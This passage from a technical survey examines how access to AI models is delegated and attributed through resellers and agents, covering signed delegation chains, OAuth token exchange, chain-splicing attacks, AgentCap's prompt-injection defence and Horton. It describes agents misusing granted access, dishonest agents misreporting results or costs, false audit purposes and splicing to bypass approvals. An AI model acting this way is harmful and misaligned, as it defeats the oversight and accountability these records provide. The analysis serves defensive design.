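Holders can also share private keys. When Niyikiza announced the draft on the OAuth working group's mailing list, Neil Madden objected that every parent token stays valid after a new one is derived and travels with the request, whereas someone who adds a caveat to a macaroon passes on only the new tag. He asked what would stop an agent at the end of a chain from presenting the root token. Niyikiza, posting as Niki (2026), replied that the agent would also need the private key that matches the root token, and that the protocol assumes parties do not share private keys across delegation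 boundaries. The key requirement helps against thieves, but a reseller who wants to give a customer untraceable access can break the assumption by sending the customer a copy of its key.

One way to connect keys with organisations is to have each organisation sign a statement about the agent. In *InterSAGE*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose an identity card with separate signed statements about an agent's developer, its code, its operator and the setting in which it runs. An attacker who took over the operator's systems then could not pass the agent off as another developer's. Zou and colleagues argue that earlier designs each tie a key to only one of these four things. *InterSAGE* is a position paper that leaves performance tests and detailed proofs to later work. If P trusted the card's issuer, it would learn which company runs C's agent, but not which of that company's clients the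 agent was working for.

### Stolen keys, misuse and revocation

Niyikiza lists several threats that the format does not cover:

- A root issuer may be malicious or lose control of its signing key.
- An enforcement point may skip the checks.
- A thief who has a holder's private key can use everything that the holder's token allows until the token expires.
- An agent may misuse the access it has. The tokens restrict which calls it can make, but not which of them it chooses, in what order, or how often.
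- An attacker may extract a model's weights or instructions and use them to predict or manipulate the agent.

Theft and misuse matter most for attribution, because in both cases P receives a genuine chain and proof. Niyikiza recommends rate limits, logs and behaviour monitoring as additional protection against misuse, and short lifetimes to limit the damage from theft.

The draft also has no way to revoke a single token. A server that authorizes requests offline can't detect that S has just cancelled a token, and Niyikiza regards this as inherent in the model. The substitute is again a short lifetime, and a token for one call might last only as long as the call. This is practical for software that can derive a new token whenever it needs one, but S would have to keep its systems online to renew the agent's access. Anyone who took over those systems could also renew it.

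Asor's rival draft, from September, uses the same kind of parent hash and similar rules for depth and expiry, but does include revocation. Each token can refer to a published status list, which servers download from time to time, so a server may accept a revoked token if it has not fetched the latest list. The tokens also have a subject field, but no verification step checks it.

The signature requirements differ more seriously. Asor's verification steps require a valid signature on every token and a trusted root key for the first, but do not specify which key must have signed the later ones. Niyikiza's draft requires the key named in the parent token. A server that followed Asor's steps literally could confirm that one token refers to another without confirming that the holder of the first made the second, though a delegation record needs both confirmations.

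In *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta propose adding a verifiable chain of delegation events to ordinary OAuth tokens. Asor cites another draft that puts a server in the path of every delegation, so that the server can refuse a revoked token immediately. Asor hopes to converge with Niyikiza's format. For now, a reseller that adopted one format could not assume that a provider's servers would support it.

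### What the tests covered

AIP, the agent protocol that Prakash built on Biscuit, adds names to the chain. An agent's identity is either a web address where its operator publishes the agent's public keys or, for an agent that exists only for one task, a public key. Each delegation block names the delegator and the recipient, narrows the permissions, and must contain a short text about the purpose.

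AIP adds little delay. On a single machine, multi-hop tokens added 0.18 milliseconds to a call over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In ten runs where one agent delegated a task to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, AIP took up 2.35 milliseconds of an average total of about 2.7 seconds, or 0.086%.

Prakash also tried six kinds of attack on AIP, 100 times each. AIP blocked all 600 attempts, while ordinary signed tokens without delegation rules blocked 400. Both methods rejected expired tokens, tokens signed with the wrong key, tokens with an altered character, and attempts to use a tool outside the agent's permissions. Only AIP stopped agents that delegated more often than allowed or left the purpose blank.

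These results confirm that the software applies its rules, but they are weaker evidence than 600 attempts might suggest. Most of the checks are deterministic, so repeating the same attack 100 times shows little more than trying it once. Prakash calls the blank-purpose attack "audit evasion", but AIP only checks that the purpose isn't blank, so an agent that wrote a false one would pass.

None of the six attacks involved an agent putting someone else's name in a delegation block. Prakash says each agent signs its block with its own key. But in the paper's worked example, where an orchestrator (an agent that divides up a task) delegates to a specialist, the server looks up only the root issuer's public key. That key is enough to check the signatures in an ordinary Biscuit, which has a new key for every block. To confirm that the orchestrator signed the block with its name, the server would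 also have to look up the orchestrator's published key.

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, took a different approach, in which an agent has no lasting access to its tools. Whenever its model proposes a call, a policy engine outside the model decides whether to issue a signed token for it, usually for a short time and a small number of calls. A gateway checks the token before the call reaches the tool. An agent can delegate its token to another agent in the same session. If a token allows action a on resource r, with a budget of b calls, an expiry time e and d further delegations, then the derived token must satisfy:

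a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

This rule is less flexible than Niyikiza's. A recipient can get fewer calls or less time, but the action and the resource have to stay the same, so a holder with access to a whole folder cannot use this rule to share just one file.

Every AgentCap token also contains a reference to an audit record. The code that decides whether to issue the token creates the record at the same time, listing the agent, the permission, the declared purpose and the reason for the decision. It then puts the record's ID in the token and signs the token. An investigator who finds a token can therefore look up why the policy engine issued it. But the signature covers only the record's ID, not the rest of the record, so someone who controls the log could change the record without invalidating the token unless the log has its own protection. The purpose in the record is whatever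 the model declared, and Suresh and Gao do not treat it as trustworthy.

They tested AgentCap on two sets of prompt-injection attacks, AgentDojo (949 cases) and InjecAgent (1,054 cases), with two OpenAI models:

| Test and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | With AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
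| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 69.9% |

When there was no attack, AgentCap reduced the task completion rate by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. Suresh and Gao ran each condition once and leave attackers who adapt to the defence to future work.

AgentCap's defence relies in large part on checking where the details of a tool call came from. If an agent tries to send money, for example, AgentCap looks for the recipient in the user's instruction or another trusted source, and blocks the payment if the name appears only in an email or document that an attacker could have written. The attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o either sought a misleading text answer, which involves no tool, or used details that the policy had not marked for checking.

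These benchmarks tested whether AgentCap could control what an agent does with its tools. Suresh and Gao tested delegation only in small scenarios, where AgentCap blocked all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in another session. They leave delegation between agents run by different organisations to future work, but this is the kind of delegation that occurs in an access chain.

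Neither set of tests included a legitimate holder who was secretly acting for someone else, such as C's agent working for another client of C's. A token check would have nothing to reject in such a case. Prakash says that AIP does not prevent misuse within granted permissions or collusion between agents, although the chain would give an investigator a starting point. AgentCap treats the user's instruction as trusted, so if a user asks for a payment on behalf of a stranger, the recipient's name passes the check. A realistic test would have to include evidence from outside the token, such as payments and login records, and measure how often investigators could use it to find the hidden client.

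### Who vouches for the work

A delegation chain records what an agent was allowed to do, and AIP can also record what the agent did. When an agent finishes, it may add a completion block with a hash of the result, the cost and the number of text tokens used. By default, the agent that did the work writes and signs this block. The signature identifies who made the claims, but as Prakash acknowledges, a dishonest agent can misreport its results or costs. For stronger assurance, the delegator or an outside party such as an auditor can check the result and add its own signature, though AIP does not require this.

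This matters more for some claims than for others. P counts the text tokens its models process, so it does not need the agent's figure, but it has no such count for work the agent did elsewhere. A hash can show that a file is the one the agent delivered, but somebody has to read it to judge its quality.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that the delegator check the work and then sign a credential certifying that the other agent completed the task. But a delegator can lie too, and one threat they list is that it falsely reports failure to damage a competitor's reputation. Their remedy is to have the worker deposit money in advance and to require a delegator who disputes the result to deposit a matching sum. If software cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who loses the money.

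They extend this to longer chains. Suppose agent A gives a task to agent B, which gives part of it to agent C. A has a contract only with B. B therefore checks C's work and passes C's signed statement on to A, and A checks both B's own work and whether B checked C's work properly. Liability also follows the contracts. If C's mistake causes A a loss, B is still liable to A, and B can claim against C.

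In the example, P could claim against R for damage that C's agent caused, R could claim against S, and S could claim against C. P could be compensated without knowing that C exists, so for that purpose these claims could replace some of the attribution that tokens fail to provide. This would work only if R's contract covered the damage and R could pay. To keep C from coming back through another reseller, P would still need to identify C or have R and S do it.

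The proposal is less clear about how much of the chain P should see. Tomašev and colleagues accept that B may not want to reveal its supplier to A, and suggest that B could send a signed summary of the supplier's performance. Elsewhere they want B to hand over the supplier's own signed statement, and they call for a permanent record of who delegated what to whom. A supplier could nominally satisfy all three requests by signing with a key that A cannot connect to a name, but A still would not know who the supplier is.

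For long chains they also suggest "liability firebreaks", points where an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human at the top for new authority. They also warn against putting people into a chain merely to absorb the blame. An agent has no money unless somebody provides it, so in practice its operator would have to accept the liability. If S's agent signed to accept it, P would have a promise signed with a key, but would still need to know which company had agreed to pay.

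## The delegation record in OAuth token exchange

In OAuth, a holder who wants a narrower token, or a token for somebody else, usually asks an authorization server for one. The server writes the delegation record into the new token and signs the token. The whole delegation history therefore has one signature, whereas a signed delegation chain has one for each step.

### Exchanging one token for another

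The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) sets out the procedure. A request to the authorization server contains a subject token, which represents the party whose access somebody wants to use. It can also contain an actor token, which represents the party that would use that access.

Suppose P runs an authorization server for its models, and R, S and C's agent use it to pass on access:

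1. S sends the server R's token as the subject token and S's own credential as the actor token.
2. The server checks both and issues a token with R as the subject and S as the actor.
3. When S brings in C's agent, S sends the server this new token as the subject token and the agent's credential as the actor token.
4. The server issues another token. R is still the subject, C's agent is now the current actor, and S is an earlier actor.

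The final token would contain something like this:

```
{
  "iss": "provider-p",
  "sub": "reseller-r",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-c",
    "act": {
      "sub": "company-s"
    }
  }
}
```

The `iss` field names the issuer and the first `sub` names the subject. The outer `act` ("actor") field contains the current actor, and the `act` nested inside it contains the earlier one. Another exchange would nest both one level deeper.

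S can ask for a token with fewer permissions or for a particular service, but the standard lets the server decide whether the new token must be narrower than the old one. The old token stays valid, and revoking it does not automatically revoke the new one.

If S sends R's token without an actor token, the server cannot record a delegation. It can issue a new token that names R alone, and anyone who receives that token will treat S as R. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. In delegation, S keeps its own identity and the token shows that S is acting for R. Even when the server receives both tokens, its operator decides whether the new one names both parties. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity systems for AI agents, warns that unmodified OAuth pushes agents to either impersonate their users or use overly broad API keys, and that both destroy accountability.

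The standard also limits how recipients may use the history. When P decides whether to allow a request, it must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". If P had banned S for misconduct, it could not refuse C's agent just because S appears in the nested field. This caution makes sense because a server that copies earlier actors' names into a reissued token has not necessarily authenticated those actors independently, as *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out.

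The server also needs a reliable way to identify the subject. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login system built on OAuth, so that people can delegate authority to agents. OpenID Connect already produces an "ID token" with information about the person who logged in, and South and colleagues think the same approach could work for agents. Under their proposal, users could also set a policy once and have it apply to all their agents. An ID token could connect the start of a chain to a person, but it doesn't show what the agents did after the login. As of April 2026, *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that traces authority through several agents back to a human in a way that every server along the chain can verify.

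### Chain splicing

In February 2026, Chiradeep Chhaya sent the IETF's OAuth working group a report called *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*. It describes how a dishonest intermediary can get an honest server to sign a delegation that never took place.

In the example, suppose another contractor, D, has an agent that works only for a different reseller, Q. S already holds a token with R as the subject and S as the actor. S also gets hold of a credential for D's agent, either by copying it from a shared log or because D hands it over. The attack then works as follows:

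1. S sends the server its own token as the subject token and the credential of D's agent as the actor token.
2. The server checks the subject token. It is genuine and has not expired.
3. The server checks the actor token. It is also genuine and has not expired.
4. The server signs a new token with R as the subject, D's agent as the current actor and S as the earlier actor.

The server followed the standard, which does not require it to check whether the two tokens belong to the same delegation. (Chhaya's write-up describes the subject token simply as the user's token. For the intermediary to appear in the result, it has to be a token that already names the intermediary.)

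The record's accuracy depends on how S got the credential. If S copied it from a log, D's agent had no part in the request, and P's records will attribute S's request to D. If D handed it over, D's agent may really be using R's access, in which case the names are correct but neither R nor P agreed to the delegation. Chhaya treats both as fabricated histories, though the log names an innocent party only in the case of theft.

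S could already use R's access before the attack. The attack also lets S use another name, along with any permissions that P gives to D's agent but not to S. In one of Chhaya's scenarios, an agent can roll back a company's live software, normally only after an engineer has approved it in an emergency. By splicing, an ordinary build agent could make it look as though a routine software release had called on the rollback agent, and so bypass the approval. In another, an agent that a hospital approved only for radiology reports appears to be working for a cancer doctor and may gain access to that doctor's patient records.

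These scenarios are hypothetical. Chhaya worked from the text of the standard, with help from the AI models Claude and Gemini, and did not report a test against a running server. The reasoning applies to any server that does no more than the standard requires, but a server with stricter rules could refuse the exchange.

### Objections and replies

Chhaya expected some people to call this a mistake by implementers, since the standard already tells them to treat earlier actors as informational, but argued in the report that people will rely on the history anyway. Auditors use it to identify who authorized an action, and policy software may use it to check whether a human was involved or how many agents the authority passed through.

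In the spliced token, D's agent is the *current* actor, and the standard allows P to base access decisions on the current actor. The false name can therefore affect those decisions unless another exchange moves it down a level, where it is only informational.

Splicing requires only a dishonest or compromised intermediary, so it can happen even when the authorization server is trustworthy, as OAuth assumes. A large system may have many such intermediaries. If the chain crosses several organizations, each with its own server, a later server may also accept a spliced token because it trusts the server that signed it.

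The history's loose protection could also be useful, because it lets a server remove names for privacy. Chhaya replies that a server could replace a removed step with a signed note. Without such a note, a recipient can't tell an honest deletion from a splice.

In March, Jean-François Lombardo of Amazon Web Services raised the most substantial objection on the mailing list. Agents often choose their helpers while they work, so a server cannot know in advance who will need a token. Lombardo therefore thought that each server should decide which exchanges to accept according to its own risks, and that the standard needed more guidance but perhaps not more requirements. He also noted that a record of the whole chain discloses past interactions. Chhaya agreed about the complex cases, but replied that implementers can weigh a risk only if they have heard of it, and that he knew of no mainstream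 authorization server that checks the integrity of delegation chains. By then Chhaya was mainly asking for the specification to name the attacks. That seems a reasonable minimum, since it would take implementers little work and leave the decision with them.

Lombardo also questioned the report's real-world precedent, CVE-2025-55241, a vulnerability in Microsoft's login service Entra ID. Entra ID had put actor tokens inside an unsigned token, and one of Microsoft's services did not check that the actor token came from the organization whose data it was opening, so an attacker could change the user identifier and impersonate somebody in another organization. Microsoft fixed this in July 2025. Lombardo pointed out that checking signatures would have prevented the attack, but a spliced token would pass that check because its signature is valid. Chhaya conceded that the connection was weaker than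 the report had suggested. The case shows how serious it can be when a service accepts an actor token from the wrong context, but it is not an example of splicing.

### What an audit log can prove

Suppose P keeps every token it receives, and a year later an investigator checks the one that names D's agent and finds that its signature is valid. The signature proves that the authorization server issued the token and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't prove that D's agent took part. Checking the signature again or finding the same token in R's logs adds no evidence that it did, because every copy contains the same claim, which the server signed after S gave it mismatched inputs. The valid signature could even make things worse if the investigator stops looking because of it.

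The authorization server may have better evidence in its own log. If it makes clients identify themselves, it can record that S, not D's agent, asked for the exchange. Tokens also have an optional field, `client_id`, for the program that requested them. This evidence is not conclusive, because S also submitted the credential of C's agent in the honest exchange above, and the log would show the same pattern for both. To tell them apart, the investigator would need other evidence, such as D's own logs or a record of R's instructions.

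### Ways to prevent a splice

The proposed remedies differ in who has to approve or sign a step. This matters because S is the dishonest party here, so its signature doesn't help.

| Remedy | S stole the credential of D's agent | D handed it over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List of permitted actors in the subject token | stops the splice if D's agent is not on the list | the same |
| Ledger of approved delegations | stops it if S cannot add entries alone | the same |
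| Receipt signed by the authorization server | does not stop it | does not stop it |
| Record signed by the delegator | does not stop it, because S can sign | does not stop it |
| Proof signed by the new actor | stops it if P insists on a proof | does not stop it |

The standard already has an optional field, `may_act`, that lists permitted actors. If the token that S holds permits only C's agent, the server can refuse any exchange that adds D's agent. However, this check covers only the actor's identity. If C's agent also works for another company, S could take the agent's credential from that job and use it in this exchange.

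Ayesha Dissanayaka, who is working on a related OAuth draft, agreed on the mailing list that there was a gap but thought listing every possible helper in advance was impractical. Dissanayaka described an alternative in which S would first ask the server for a token intended for one particular agent. The server would check its policy or ask the user, and would later accept only that agent as the actor. Chhaya supported this but warned that the policy check is essential, because without it S could ask for a token intended for D's agent. The alternative would also add a request to the server at every step, and no agent could delegate to another while the server was down.

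Chhaya also suggests that the server keep a ledger of delegations and compare each chain with it. If the ledger only lists the tokens that the server has issued, it will include the spliced token, since the server issued it. To be useful, the ledger needs an entry made before the exchange by someone other than S. For example, R could register the agents that S may use.

In *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (2026), McGuinness proposes that every server that adds an actor also sign a receipt for that step. The receipts travel with the token, and each contains a hash of the one before it, much like the parent hash in a signed delegation chain. If a chain passes through servers at several organizations, a dishonest server at the end cannot invent the earlier steps, because it cannot forge the other servers' signatures. But if S fools a server into adding a false step, the server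 will sign a receipt for that step too. McGuinness states that receipts prove only that trusted issuers attested to the steps, and advises deployments with a single trusted server to consider whether receipts are worth the overhead. Receipts would add almost nothing in the example, where P runs the only server.

Receipts can also allow splicing. Organizations may use different identifiers for the same user, so McGuinness allows older receipts to name a different subject from the current token. An April version of the draft warned that a receipt from an unrelated user's chain could then fit if it names the same actor. Recipients must not rely on a receipt that names a different subject for access decisions unless they can confirm that both identifiers belong to the same user.

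*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a signature from the delegator, the party that passes on the authority. The authorization server must sign the record of each step, and the delegator should sign it too. With both signatures, a dishonest server could not invent a delegation by S, and S could not later deny one. But the agent that receives the authority does not sign, so S and a deceived server could still produce a fully signed record that names D's agent.

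D's agent would be better protected if nobody could add it to a chain without its signature. McGuinness proposes this in *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (2026). Before the server issues a token, the new actor signs a short proof that names itself, the subject and the service where it will use the token. S cannot make this proof with a credential copied from a log, unless the log also contained the agent's private key. There are some conditions:

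- P must refuse tokens without proofs, because a dishonest server could otherwise just leave them out.
- P must get the agent's public key from a source that does not depend on the server it wants to guard against.
- Until a proof expires, somebody who has it can put it in another token for the same subject, actor and service. The proof shows that the agent agreed to that relationship, not that it agreed to one particular token.

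None of this helps if D cooperates with S, since D's agent will then sign. An access rule can still block the delegation, but the agent's signature is not evidence that R approved it.

### Hiding intermediaries and proving the path

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define six profiles, some of which would let a reseller hide its customers from P. The profiles combine three levels of disclosure with two levels of evidence. For the chain from R through S to C's agent, the levels of disclosure would work like this:

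| Disclosure | Actors that P sees in the token |
| --- | --- |
| Full | S and C's agent |
| Subset | whichever of them the authorization server selects, possibly neither |
| Actor only | C's agent |

In the "declared" profiles, P trusts the authorization server's assertion that the chain is continuous. In the "verified" profiles, every actor also signs a proof of its own step. The authorization server keeps these proofs and puts a cryptographic commitment in the token. The commitment is a short value that ties the new step to all the earlier ones, and an investigator can later compare the stored proofs with it. The parties choose a profile at the start and cannot change it later, so S could not switch to a less revealing one when it brings in C's agent.

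If S's name is hidden and P sees only C's agent, P cannot apply a rule about S. Prasad and colleagues say that a service whose decisions depend on the path needs a profile that discloses the relevant part of it. P also cannot check the hidden actors' signatures itself, so it has to trust the authorization server to keep the proofs and produce them on request.

McGuinness instead puts the evidence in the token, so that P can check it without asking anyone. This makes information harder to hide. Removing a receipt from the middle breaks the chain of hashes, so a server that looks up receipts for P must hand over all the receipts it has for a token or none. The proofs signed by actors reveal even more, because anyone who obtains one can prove to others that the agent took part, even after the token has expired. McGuinness calls this both the purpose of the design and its main privacy drawback.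 A smaller, practical drawback is that each proof typically adds 400 to 800 bytes to the token.

It also matters who runs the authorization server. If P runs it, as in the example, P sees every exchange and can learn about S from its own records, even if the token leaves that information out. If R runs it, R can hide its customers from P, but R also keeps the evidence about its own conduct and could lose or withhold it. An independent operator could hide customers' names from P and release them in an investigation. P and R would both have to trust that operator and agree beforehand on when it must disclose a name and how long it must keep the proofs.

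## Horton: recording who is responsible for a shared capability

In every design so far, a reseller can hide a customer by sending the customer's requests as its own. Horton, a protocol from 2007, does not prevent this, but it assigns the reseller the blame for whatever a hidden customer does. In *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems*, Miller, Donnelley and Karp (2007) wanted to answer the old criticism that nobody can tell from a capability's use whom to blame, because it works for anyone who holds it. They cited a 1987 technical report for this criticism and wrote that nobody had yet refuted it.

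Horton's designers thought that a secure system must be able to limit the damage people do and cut off whoever does it. A wiki does both. Untrusted users can edit its pages but can only read the page history, so an administrator can restore a damaged page and suspend the user who damaged it. Capabilities are good at limiting damage, because a user can give a program only the access it needs. Access control lists are better for assigning blame, because the system can tag each action with the name of the user it supposedly serves. Horton adds names to capabilities without changing the programs that use them.

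### A separate path for Bob

Suppose Alice has access to Carol's service and wants to share it with Bob. (In the earlier example, Carol is the provider P, Alice the reseller R and Bob the software company S.) The three do not trust each other, so each puts small programs between its own software and the others'. A proxy handles outgoing requests to one party, and a stub handles incoming requests from one party. Carol's stub for Alice logs every request it receives as Alice's. Carol can stop serving Alice by switching that stub off.

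Each party also has a public identity and a matching secret, which work much like a public and a private key. Anyone can use Bob's public identity to seal a box, and only Bob's secret opens it. The protocol then works as follows:

1. Alice's software sends Bob's public identity to Carol and asks her to create a stub for him.
2. Carol's software creates the stub and labels it "Bob". Carol can add her own checks here.
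3. Carol does not give Alice the stub. She writes a small function, `provide`, that can hand the stub over, seals it in a box for Bob, and gives Alice the box.
4. Alice passes the box to Bob along with Carol's public identity.
5. Bob opens the box and finds `provide`. He sets up an empty slot and a function, `fill`, that can put something in the slot. He seals `fill` in a box for Carol and calls `provide` with this box.
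6. `provide` opens the box with Carol's secret and uses `fill` to put the stub in Bob's slot.
7. Bob creates a proxy for the stub and labels it "Carol", so that he can blame her if the service is bad.

From then on, Bob's requests reach Carol through his own stub. If he abuses the service, Carol can disable that stub without affecting Alice's access.

Carol must take part in every delegation, much as P's authorization server does in OAuth token exchange. With SPKI certificates, Alice can delegate to Bob without involving Carol. Miller, Donnelley and Karp left doing this with capabilities alone to future work.

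Horton's logs are also weaker evidence than a signed chain. Miller, Donnelley and Karp deliberately avoided non-repudiation, which would let one party prove to outsiders what another had done. They accepted that a party could put false entries in its own log and so mislead itself. Carol's log is enough for her to decide whom to cut off, but in a dispute with Bob, a court would have to trust her account unless Bob had also signed his requests.

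### Why simpler versions fail

The exchange of sealed boxes keeps Alice from using Bob's new stub herself. Carol could save several steps by giving Alice the stub to pass on, but Alice could then keep a copy and send her own requests through it, which Carol would log as Bob's.

Carol could prevent that by sealing the stub itself in a box for Bob. Alice could not open this box, but she could throw it away. Anyone can seal a box for Bob, so Alice could put her own stub in a new box and tell him it came from Carol. Bob would then be using a service that Alice ran, and would blame Carol for its wrong answers.

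In the full protocol, Alice can still write a false `provide` function and seal it for Bob. But when Bob calls it, he supplies a box that only Carol can open. Alice can't get the `fill` function inside, so she can't put her own stub in Bob's slot. Miller, Donnelley and Karp call the two attacks "Alice frames Bob" and "Alice frames Carol" on the download page for their software.

The paper supports all this with code and reasoning. It assumes that Alice already has sound connections to Bob and Carol, and shows that a new connection between Bob and Carol will also be sound. It does not cover how the first connections are made.

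### Blame for undeclared sharing

Alice can let Bob use her stub, or send his requests herself, instead of asking Carol for a new one. Carol then blames Alice for what Bob does, because every request comes through Alice's stub. If Alice doesn't want the blame, she has a reason to ask Carol for a separate stub for Bob.

Some people will want to take responsibility for how others use the access they share. A company, for example, may prefer to answer for its contractors itself rather than introduce each one to its suppliers. Miller, Donnelley and Karp call it "a feature, not a bug" that Alice can share her access and keep full responsibility for it.

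The strength of the incentive depends on what Alice has to lose. Suppose she earns an extra $500 a month by keeping her customers secret, and there is a 10% chance each month that one of them misbehaves and Carol cuts Alice off. In general, Alice does better to declare her customers if

p × L > g

where p is the chance of losing her access, L is what the loss would cost her and g is what she gains from secrecy. If L is $3,000, her expected loss is $300 a month and secrecy pays. If L is $10,000, the expected loss is $1,000 and she should declare them. An account that Alice opened under a false name and can replace within an hour is worth very little to her, so the threat of losing it hardly matters.

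A reseller may also gain a lot from secrecy. Horton puts Bob in direct contact with Carol, who could offer him a lower price and leave Alice out. If Carol's rules exclude Bob, Alice cannot declare him and must either hide him or lose the sale. Some relays that resell access to AI models earn their income from forwarding, as the section on resale describes.

If Carol sets a tight limit on the depth of delegation, she can weaken the record, because such a limit tempts people to share their own credentials, as Niyikiza warned. In *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, Karp describes a user who cannot derive a query-only token for a program she only partly trusts. If she gives the program her own credential instead, it can also update the database in her name.

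Karp would rather ask people not to delegate, or to delegate only under a stated policy, and let them record a reason when they make an exception. He thinks most people want to follow such rules unless the rules keep them from doing their jobs. This is plausible for a company's own staff, but a request would have little effect on a reseller whose profits depend on hiding its customers.

### Is Bob another name for Alice?

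If Alice invents Bob, she can abuse the service under his name, let Carol switch off his stub, and come back with an invented Bill. Miller, Donnelley and Karp therefore advise Carol to cut off Bob alone only if she believes he is not a pseudonym for Alice. Until then, it is safer to hold Alice responsible for Bob's actions as well as her own.

Horton does not help Carol find out, because she got Bob's public identity from Alice, who can easily create as many identities as she likes.

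Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* proves general limits on what Carol could learn without a trusted authority. If she accepts any newcomer whom q existing members vouch for, any q dishonest members can together create an unlimited number of false identities. In Horton, Alice introduces Bob on her own, so if Carol relies on the introduction, q is 1 and Alice could create false identities without accomplices.

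Carol could instead make every newcomer prove that they have some resource, for example by solving a hard computational puzzle within a short time. This limits the number of false identities, but a dishonest party with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can still present ρ identities (rounded down). If Carol wants to admit customers who have only one server, a company with 500 similar servers can pose as 500 customers. Carol also has to test everyone at the same time, because otherwise Alice can use the same servers to pass the test as Bob today and as Bill tomorrow.

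The remaining option is for somebody Carol trusts to check identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* concludes from Douceur's proofs that trusted certification is the only approach that could completely eliminate false identities. Certification works only if the certifying authority gives each person or organisation exactly one identity, and according to the survey, Douceur offered no way to ensure this.

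Carol might check identity by looking at a passport or an entry in a company register, which would make it much harder for Alice to invent Bob. But Alice could set up a second company, legally separate from her first, or pay a real person called Bob to open an account and send Alice's requests through it. In the second case, Carol would be right that Bob is not Alice but still wrong about who was using the service.

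### Why Carol cannot prevent sharing

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* distinguishes permission from authority. Permission is what the system lets a program do directly, while authority also includes what the program can bring about through others. Suppose Alice has permission to read a file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, he still has no permission, but he has authority to read the file because Alice is acting as his proxy.

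The same thing can happen with an AI model:

1. Carol allows Alice to send prompts to the model and read the answers.
2. Bob sends Alice a prompt.
3. Alice signs it with her own key and sends it to Carol.
4. Carol returns the answer to Alice, who passes it on to Bob.

Carol receives exactly what she would have received if Alice had written the prompt. A rule that blocked a prompt Bob sent through Alice would also block the same prompt from Alice alone. Carol may notice a suspicious pattern, such as requests in twenty languages at all hours, but a large translation agency could produce the same pattern honestly.

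This argument assumes that Alice and Bob can communicate. In their 2003 paper on myths about capabilities, Miller, Yee and Shapiro rejected the broader claim that capability systems can never limit the spread of access, because the designer of an object-capability system can prevent two programs from communicating.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro were partly replying to an argument Boebert made in 1984. In Boebert's example, one program writes a capability into memory, and another program that should not have the capability reads it there. The three pointed out that most capability systems transfer capabilities and data through separate operations, so a designer can let a program pass data without letting it pass capabilities.

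A relay, however, only has to receive text and send text back, which is an ordinary exchange of data and doesn't require transferring a capability. To stop it, Carol would have to cut off all two-way communication between Alice and Bob. An operating system's designer can do that to two programs on one computer (though Miller and Shapiro set aside covert channels, which are hidden ways to communicate that the system's rules don't cover). But a model provider can't do it to another company, especially one that makes its money serving customers like Bob.

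### Partial remedies

Alice can share her access by giving Bob a copy of her key, or by keeping the key and forwarding his requests. Popov (2018), in *The Token Binding Protocol Version 1.0*, describes both as limits of that standard, which ties a token to a key that the client uses to sign for each encrypted connection. The common remedies do more about copying than about forwarding:

| Remedy | Does it stop copying? | Does it stop forwarding? |
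| --- | --- | --- |
| Key locked in hardware | mostly, if a thief tries it; not always if the holder is willing | no |
| Device attestation | yes, if the hardware is secure | no |
| Identity checks | no | no |
| Credentials that are costly to lend | no, but they make it risky for the holder | no |

**Hardware keys.** W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), a draft web standard, lets a browser tie a login session to a private key that it stores as securely as the device allows. Google's *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* describes using secure hardware for this, the Trusted Platform Module on Windows and the Secure Enclave on macOS. Malicious software can't copy a key from this hardware to another device. But as with DPoP, software on the same device can probably still get signatures from the key, so Alice could run a program that signs Bob's requests.

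Alice may also be able to copy the key. W3C warns that an attacker who controls the browser when a session begins can register a key that is not in secure hardware. Alice controls her own browser, so she could do the same and send Bob the key. The draft standard is meant to protect users from thieves, and it gives the website no guarantee about which device holds the session or what state that device is in.

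**Device attestation.** A website could stop Alice from substituting an ordinary key by demanding an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that the key is inside a genuine secure chip. She could still forward requests, because the chip cannot detect where a prompt came from. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) similarly notes that if somebody has corrupted the input to an AI chip's security module, the output is untrustworthy even when the module has processed it correctly.

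Alice can also buy a second device and present it as Bob's. Douceur noted that systems that recognise machines by built-in keys rely on the issuer of those keys as their identity authority.

Secure hardware can make a key easier to share. *Keys in the Clouds* (2018) describes a server that keeps its users' keys in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor. An owner can let another user sign with a key for a set period or a set number of times without handing it over, and can audit every operation. This gives the owner a good record of delegation, but a service that receives the signatures would see the same key whoever requested them. The server identifies users by username and password, so even the owner's record shows only which account requested a signature, not who was using the account.

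Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *Liquefaction*, used the same kind of hardware to build a cryptocurrency wallet that lets several people use one private key under rules the hardware enforces. They wanted to show that it is fragile to assume each private key has a single owner. If Carol accepted any attested chip without checking what software it ran, she could confirm that Alice's key had never left the chip even while twenty people were paying to use it.

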